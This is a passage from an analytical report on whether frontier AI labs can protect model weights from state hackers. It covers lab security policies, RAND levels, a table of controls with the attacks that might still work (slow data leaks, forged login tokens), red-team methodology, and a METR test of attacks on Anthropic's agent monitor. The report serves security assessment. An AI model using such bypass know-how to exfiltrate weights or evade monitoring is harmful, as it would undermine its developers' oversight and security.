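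State hackers have less to fear from such a mistake. It might expose their operation, but their own government is unlikely to prosecute them. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, similarly warned that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can.

### Interception, compelled help and unpublished flaws

AI does not give private firms the legal power to tap cables or order telephone companies to cooperate. It may make those powers more useful to states, because a model can sort through far more intercepted traffic than human analysts can. If developers use AI to close the ordinary ways into their networks, states will have more reason to rely on interception, recruited insiders and pressure on suppliers, all methods that testers cannot match.

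Unpublished findings about software flaws give states another reason to break into AI companies, just as F5's records of unfixed flaws made F5 worth attacking. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues said they were withholding details of flaws that included some in cryptography libraries, the shared code that programs use to encrypt data. If such a flaw weakened the encryption itself, a state that had recorded traffic for years might be able to read some of it, whereas a red team would have no such recordings.

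## What AI companies claim about state attackers and what reviewers found

On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that AI companies' unpublished discoveries about encryption posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two days later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to state hackers. Anthropic had already publicly admitted much the same about itself.

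### Which attackers the companies name

Some AI developers' policies are much more specific than others about which attackers their security should stop. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 was the clearest, aiming to keep a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework used RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, SL3 for ones that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for ones that could fully automate it. These were recommendations for the whole industry, so they don't show which level Google had reached.

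OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework listed safeguards for its more dangerous models, including outside audits, but did not tie them to RAND's levels. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta would presumably decide what was practicable, so an outsider would struggle to show it had broken the promise.

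Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic alone put five versions of its own into effect between February and July 2026.

### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. The strongest level in use in early 2026 was ASL-3, which covered the company's most capable models. (Despite the similar name, it is not RAND's SL3.) In February 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described ASL-3 as protection against most attackers who might try to steal model weights, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It then listed the attackers that ASL-3 was not meant to stop:

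- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from zero-days
- "sophisticated insiders"

The first exclusion covers any state programme aimed at the company, and gives new attack methods and compromised employees as examples. If Midnight Blizzard guessed an Anthropic password as part of a targeted operation, that attack would be out of scope too. An appendix in the same report excludes only state attackers with capabilities such as new chains of zero-days. Anthropic wrote there that stopping them would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

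The third exclusion is also broader than it sounds. A footnote defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer who works with the weights every day would qualify, even if they knew nothing about hacking.

In May 2025, Anthropic widened this exclusion from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, according to its own list of changes (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The timing suggests that the company adjusted the standard to fit what it could achieve. Still, a promise is more useful to outsiders when the company keeps it, even if that means promising less.

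RAND's third security level, SL3, requires stopping insiders as well as crime syndicates. A company that aims to stop the syndicates but not the insiders with the most useful access would therefore fall slightly short of SL3, even if its defenses worked as planned.

### Ten controls

The February report lists ten "notable" controls on the weights. The last column of the table is inferred from the breaches described earlier, which suggest what some of these controls would stop.

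| Control | What it should make harder | What might still work |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how fast data can leave | Copying the weights out overnight | Sending small amounts for months |
| A second employee must approve access | Using one stolen account | Taking over the system that checks for approval |
| Only approved programs run on staff devices | Installing a remote-control program, as at RSA | Using commands built into the operating system, or a backdoor on a network appliance |
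| Physical security keys for logging in | Guessing a password, as at Microsoft | Forging login tokens with a provider's stolen key |
| Sensitive requests must come from approved network locations | Using a stolen login from the attacker's own machine | Working through a machine inside the network |

The limit on outgoing data is probably the most useful control against a thief in a hurry. Anthropic says the weights take up several terabytes. At 10 megabytes a second, sending out 2 terabytes would take a little over two days.

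A thief who went undetected for 393 days, the average for the BRICKSTORM intruders, could remove 2 terabytes at about 59 kilobytes a second, less than an ordinary video call uses. Anthropic claims only that the limit makes theft slower and easier to detect, so the company still needs monitoring that can detect a small, steady leak.

The other five controls are hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts, approval of individual devices, restrictions on where the weights can be stored, barriers between parts of the network, and central monitoring. These are serious measures, and several of the companies in the six breaches lacked at least one of them where it mattered. But the appendix names no outside tester and gives no test results, so it provides no evidence of how the controls performed against an attacker.

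### What changed in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has an appendix on weight security. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new zero-day chains were still out of scope. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer, itself included, currently stops such attackers.

Anthropic's statement about itself is good evidence, because a company gains little by inventing weaknesses in its own security. Its statement about its rivals is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems and its own shortcomings look more acceptable if everyone shares them. That statement is probably still right, because RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and because no developer has published evidence of stopping a determined state.

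The company also expected the problem to get harder for three reasons. It was adding computers at more providers, some with less mature security. AI was improving attackers' abilities faster than defences were improving. And as Anthropic closed other ways of getting at its models' abilities, such as training a copy on their answers, stealing the weights would become more attractive.

The August report lists the same ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and didn't say which six. In February it had marked a redaction on only one. The company may have found more weaknesses, written about them more frankly or become more cautious about publishing them. Hiding a weakness from attackers is reasonable, but it also keeps outside readers from telling a minor caveat from a serious weakness.

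According to the August report, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform in April 2026 and obtained a key to several models. They had access to the restricted Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out and reported that nobody had reached any model weights. Using a model is much less serious than copying it, but contractors who were neither a state unit nor Anthropic employees still got past a restriction that the company considered important.

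### Who has tested the companies

In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 security. The company intended to hire a "diverse range" of outside red teams and penetration testers. It also planned to simulate corrupt employees and tampered software from suppliers, test physical break-ins, and plant fake model weights that would raise an alarm if anyone touched them. These are sensible ways to imitate a state attacker. Anthropic did not name the testing firms in the plan.

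The outside reviews of Anthropic with published findings mostly concern risks other than state attackers. In early 2026, a staff member at METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. The exercise tested whether Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model, but a foreign intelligence service would have other ways in.

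METR also reviewed the February risk report's section on AI that automates research, using unpublished material from Anthropic. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. So Anthropic has let outsiders see confidential material and publicly disagree with the company. The same arrangement could work for weight security, with reviewers reading the full reports of past red-team tests and publishing a judgement without the technical details.

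Since April 2026, Anthropic's rules have let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, covers the reviewers' access and what their review should contain. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August report.

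In March 2025 OpenAI announced that SpecterOps, an American red-team firm, was running simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. The wide scope is promising, and OpenAI described the work as continuous, which would avoid some of the problems of a 12-week test. However, in the announcement OpenAI gave no results and did not say whether the testers had tried to reach model weights or how far they had got.

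OpenAI's defences have also failed against an attacker much smaller than a state. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The model weights should sit behind further barriers, so breaking into a company's systems doesn't necessarily give access to them. But the break-in makes it harder to argue that only a large state unit could get past the first barrier.

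### The December 2026 reviews

The *Financial Times* story of 4 December relied on two unnamed people familiar with security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. They put both companies "at or just below" SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs but not states, according to Faisal. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

Retellings of the story differ slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also puts the companies "at or just below" the level. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below the level in its opening summary, but "at or below" it in the body of the article.

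Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, took the harsher view. She told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which is far below what stopping China would require. She said that to improve, they would have to cut systems off from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and let fewer employees reach sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models, so a company that adopted them when its rivals did not would risk falling behind. That may explain why none has gone far enough.

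Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, saw a mismatch between the labs' warnings about AI and their spending on security. She said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair criticism of the exact score, because reviewers without that access can't check whether an approval rule works or whether anyone reads the alerts. Anthropic's real security level could be higher than they thought, if it had defences they didn't know about, or lower, if its controls worked badly in practice. The lack of access also means that the assessment of Anthropic was not a red-team test of its internal network.

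But the objection doesn't change the main conclusion much, because Anthropic itself reports that targeted state attacks are outside the scope of its protections. The disagreement is about whether the company is at SL3 or a little below it, and neither side claims that it could keep out China's intelligence services. If Thiergart was right that most leading labs were moving into SL3 in May 2025, the two companies have probably advanced less than one level in 19 months, while the models they were protecting became far more valuable to steal.

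### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't specify which attackers that level should stop. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signatories must set a "security goal" that states which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any others the company expects.

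The code covers states only through that last category. The company must consider its models' present and expected abilities, so a developer whose model can find zero-days would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect states to be interested. Even so, the code does not make protection against states a minimum. Its measures include outside security reviews and red-teaming, but it doesn't require testers who could match a state.

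Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Anthropic excludes many insiders, which seems hard to reconcile with a goal that has to include insiders, but the company handles legal requirements in separate documents and may set a different goal there.

California's SB 53, also passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. It lets each developer decide what grade of attacker to defend against.

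The main federal commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check. As with audits of cloud providers, an auditor could confirm that two employees approved every request for access to the weights without learning whether an intruder could bypass the approval system.

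None of these rules requires a state-grade tester, and they are less specific about testers than Europe's rules for banks. Regulators could extend the banks' minimum requirements to AI developers fairly easily, but those wouldn't produce a state-grade team either. Requiring a state-grade test would be of little use unless a government supplied some of the testers or the intelligence they need. Rosen has proposed such help, including access to classified threat assessments and government security specialists.

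## What a test by a weaker attacker can prove

Until governments provide that help, AI developers will have to rely on testers who are weaker than the attackers they fear. If four people with ordinary tools and no inside help can copy the marker file that stands in for the model weights, a state unit could almost certainly copy the weights themselves. But a state unit might succeed even if the four people fail, so a failed attempt is less informative than a successful one.

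*Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) points out that a penetration test can never prove that a system is secure, because nobody has a complete list of weaknesses to look for. The result also holds only for the time of the test, because people find new flaws and companies change their systems.

### How much a failed attack is worth

A failed attack is still some evidence of good security. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, can be used to calculate how much. The numbers in this example are invented.

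Suppose that ten of 100 AI developers could resist a state, and that those ten would also defeat any hired red team. A particular red team would break into 30 percent of the other 90. If it attacks all 100, it gets into 27 and fails at 73. Only ten of those 73 could resist a state, so a failed attack raises the chance that a developer can resist a state from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

A better team that broke into 90 percent of the vulnerable developers would fail against the other nine and the ten strong ones. About 53 percent of the developers it failed to break into (10 of 19) would therefore be strong, so a failed attack by this team is much better evidence that a developer is secure.

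If *p* is the chance before the test that a developer is secure, and *q* is the chance that the testers would break into a vulnerable developer, then the chance that the developer is secure after a failed attack is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)). To raise that chance from 10 percent to 95 percent in one test, a developer would need testers who break into 99.4 percent of vulnerable targets.

The starting point of 10 percent may be too high, since Anthropic said in August 2026 that no leading developer could stop state attackers who use new zero-day chains. If the starting point is 1 percent, a failed attack by the weaker team raises the chance to 1.4 percent, and a failed attack by the better team raises it to about 9 percent.

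Nobody knows *q*, but a developer can try to measure it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works through the same arithmetic for tests of AI models and recommends a "positive control", a target known to have the weakness. A developer could build a copy of its network, plant ten weaknesses in it and count how many the testers find. If they find six, *q* for weaknesses of that kind is around 60 percent, though with so small a sample anything from 26 to 88 percent is plausible. The developer can also plant only weaknesses it has thought of, and a state may use others.

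The example assumes that a developer able to resist a state always defeats the testers. That may not hold if the testers get a lot of help. Suppose they get so many passwords and so much other help that they break into 90 percent of vulnerable developers and 85 percent of those able to resist a state. A break-in then lowers the chance that the developer could resist a state only from 10 percent to 9.5 percent. So a break-in is a bad sign only if a state could have obtained the same help by itself.

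### Why similar tests add little

If five independent teams all failed to break into a developer, and each had a 30 percent chance of succeeding if the developer was vulnerable, the chance that it could resist a state would rise from 10 percent to about 40 percent. But red teams tend to use the same tools, read the same threat reports and work under the same legal limits, so they often miss the same things.

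Suppose 36 of the 90 vulnerable developers have an ordinary weakness, such as a neglected gateway, and the other 54 can be entered only with a secret exploit. Each team finds an ordinary weakness 75 percent of the time and never has the exploit, so its overall success rate against the 90 is still 30 percent. After one failed attack, the chance that a developer is secure is 14 percent, as before. After five, it is just under 16 percent, and more tests by similar teams can't raise it above 16 percent because those 54 developers would pass every time.

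Counting attempts within a test is even more misleading. Kaur argues that a tester who tries a hundred things, choosing each based on the last, has run only one trial. A developer that boasts of blocking thousands of attacks during a red-team exercise may therefore have evidence from a single test. It would learn more by hiring teams with different skills, such as one that specialises in cloud systems and another that breaks into buildings.

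### False confidence or useful repairs

Critics worry that weak tests create false confidence. *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* (2020) criticizes a testing manual that promises a measurement of security "void of assumptions" and reduces the result to a single score. Such a score does not show how strong the attacker was.

Poor record-keeping can make the problem worse. According to *Agentic Security* (2026), software that automatically attacks AI models often counts an attempt as a failed attack when it can't score the result, for example because of an error. This makes the target look safer than it is. The summary of a network test is misleading in the same way if it lists no weaknesses found in the backup system when the testers ran out of time before reaching it.

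Supporters reply that tests find flaws that matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says penetration testing can reveal critical flaws that even highly qualified in-house teams have missed, though it can't replace those teams. Most attackers, including many states, use ordinary weaknesses. In the invented example, even the weaker team had a 27 percent chance of getting into a developer picked at random. A test costs about £200,000, which is a good price for finding a way to steal a model that cost far more to train.

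Supporters of these tests are right that a successful attack is worth paying for, but a failed one is poor evidence of security, as critics say. A developer can avoid most of the false confidence by using tests to find things to fix, and by not citing a failed attack as evidence that its defenses could stop a state.

### Getting more from the same testers

A developer can't hire a state hacking unit, but it can change the test so that the testers' weaknesses matter less. The table compares six ways to do this.

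| Method | Part of the gap it covers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed breach | The tools and time needed to get in | Whether anyone would notice the break-in |
| Full access to designs and code | Months of studying the target | Suppliers' code, and flaws the testers overlook |
| A longer test | Time | Secret tools and legal powers |
| Leg-ups in place of zero-days | Tools | Whether a state has such an exploit, and how much noise it would make |
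| Measuring detection | Some of the knowledge of attacks that nobody has caught | A state's quieter tools |
| Design review or formal proof | All four parts, for any route the design really closes | Insiders, tampered hardware and mistaken assumptions |

RAND (2024) recommends combining several of these from SL3 upwards. The testers get employee logins and any other access that would let them test a different part of the system. They also test each independent security layer on its own, as if all the others had been breached, and the failure of one layer counts as a failure of the whole system. This substitutes for the zero-days the testers lack.

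RAND calls for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If a state had a 50 percent chance of beating each layer, it would beat two 25 percent of the time, four about 6 percent and eight about 0.4 percent. These odds hold only if the layers are independent. If they all run on Linux, or the same administrator manages them, one exploit or one bribe could defeat several at once.

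Counting leg-ups can also give a rough estimate of how many exploits an attacker would need. RAND observed that defending against an attacker with two zero-days is very different from defending against one with 50. Whenever the testers get stuck at a program that a state might have an exploit for, the control team could give them control of it and record a leg-up. If the testers reach the weights after one such leg-up, a state may need only one exploit to do the same, whereas a target that takes six is much harder. The count is an upper limit on the number of exploits needed, because a better attacker might find a route that needs fewer.

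At SL4, RAND also has testers start on the server that holds the weights and look for ways to get data out. Meanwhile, a program inside the protected area keeps trying to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. The results don't depend on whether the testers could have reached the server.

Measuring detection gives the developer more information than a pass or fail. If an intruder needs ten steps to reach the weights, and the defenders have an independent 20 percent chance of noticing each one, they will notice at least one step 89 percent of the time. If a state's quieter tools halve the chance per step, that falls to 65 percent. The test would then overstate the defenders' chance of detecting a state, but it would still show which steps need better monitoring.

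The developer also has to check that its defenders could have seen the attack. *Future-Back Threat Modeling* (2025) warns against treating a failed test and an unobservable one as the same finding. If a gateway keeps no useful logs, the lack of an alert doesn't show that nothing happened there.

### Closing a route instead of testing it

Some defences don't depend on how clever the attacker is. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for stopping OC5 operations. It keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a network with no outside connection. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long to be useful, even if nobody noticed the attempt.

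A tester with modest skills can check much of this. An engineer can send data out as fast as the hardware allows and measure the speed. A state's hackers can't exceed that speed unless they tamper with the hardware or find another way out.

The limit on outgoing data still has to be low enough to prevent a theft. For SL4, RAND suggested capping a year's output at, for example, 5 percent of the size of the weights, so a full copy would take 20 years. But RAND also advised developers to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the data or less, because a compressed or partial copy may work well enough. With a cap based on the full size, a thief who used all the outgoing capacity could have a usable copy in two years. That would be too slow for an OC4 operation, which lasts a year, but perhaps not for an OC5 operation.

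Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the exact limit. Their first draft, which covers only measures that take years to prepare, has no separate requirement for penetration testing. Some of the hardware it calls for doesn't exist yet, since the makers of current AI chips don't claim to protect against physical attacks. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

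RAND's 2026 design for a secure data centre divides the system into strictly separate parts, joins them with one-way data links, and uses formal verification for the most important components. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets its specification. Unlike a test, a proof covers every possible input, including those used in attacks nobody has thought of.

A proof is only as good as its specification and its assumptions about the hardware. For example, proving that a link carries data only one way doesn't stop a technician from walking out with a disk. The approach also needs a simple system that rarely changes. RAND's design has fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. It would suit running a finished model for a government better than research in which engineers constantly change the code.

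Reviewers can look for such gaps without knowing a state's methods. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) starts with the losses a data centre has to prevent before it considers particular threats. A reviewer who lists every way the weights could leave the building may include one that no public threat report has described.

The remaining option is to have a state carry out the test. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed quarterly exercises in which the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with zero-days, physical break-ins and deception. These exercises would cover more of the capability gap than any substitute. But the agencies might hold back their best exploits, so even these tests could understate what a foreign state would do.

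### What an honest report should state

A reader can't judge a test without knowing how strong the attack was. An honest report should therefore give at least the following:

- The attacker's grade on RAND's scale, with the evidence for it, such as the size of the team, the tools it used, and how many planted weaknesses it found in a trial. "Nation-state-level testing" is not a grade.
- The scope, including what the testers were not allowed to attack, and which permitted routes they never tried. These belong in a list of untested routes, separate from the attacks that failed.
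- The time, both in person-weeks and in calendar weeks, with the dates of the test and any major changes to the system since.
- The help the testers received, including where they got stuck, how long they had tried, and what a real attacker would have needed to get past the same obstacle.

The report should also include when the defenders first noticed the testers and whether the logs were good enough to determine this. The developer can publish a short summary without revealing the technical details.

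In an invented example, five testers attacked for 16 weeks with public tools and two implants of their own. In an earlier trial, they had found six of ten planted weaknesses. They could not attack the cloud provider's management systems or employees' home devices. After six weeks they had not got past the remote-access gateway, so the developer gave them control of it. Five weeks later they reached the server that held the weights without setting off an alarm, but they could not get the marker file out.

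The developer could cite this as evidence that its gateway would stop many OC2 attackers, but not as proof that it would stop a state. A state with one exploit for the gateway could start from the position the leg-up gave the testers, and would have much longer than five weeks to look for a way out.
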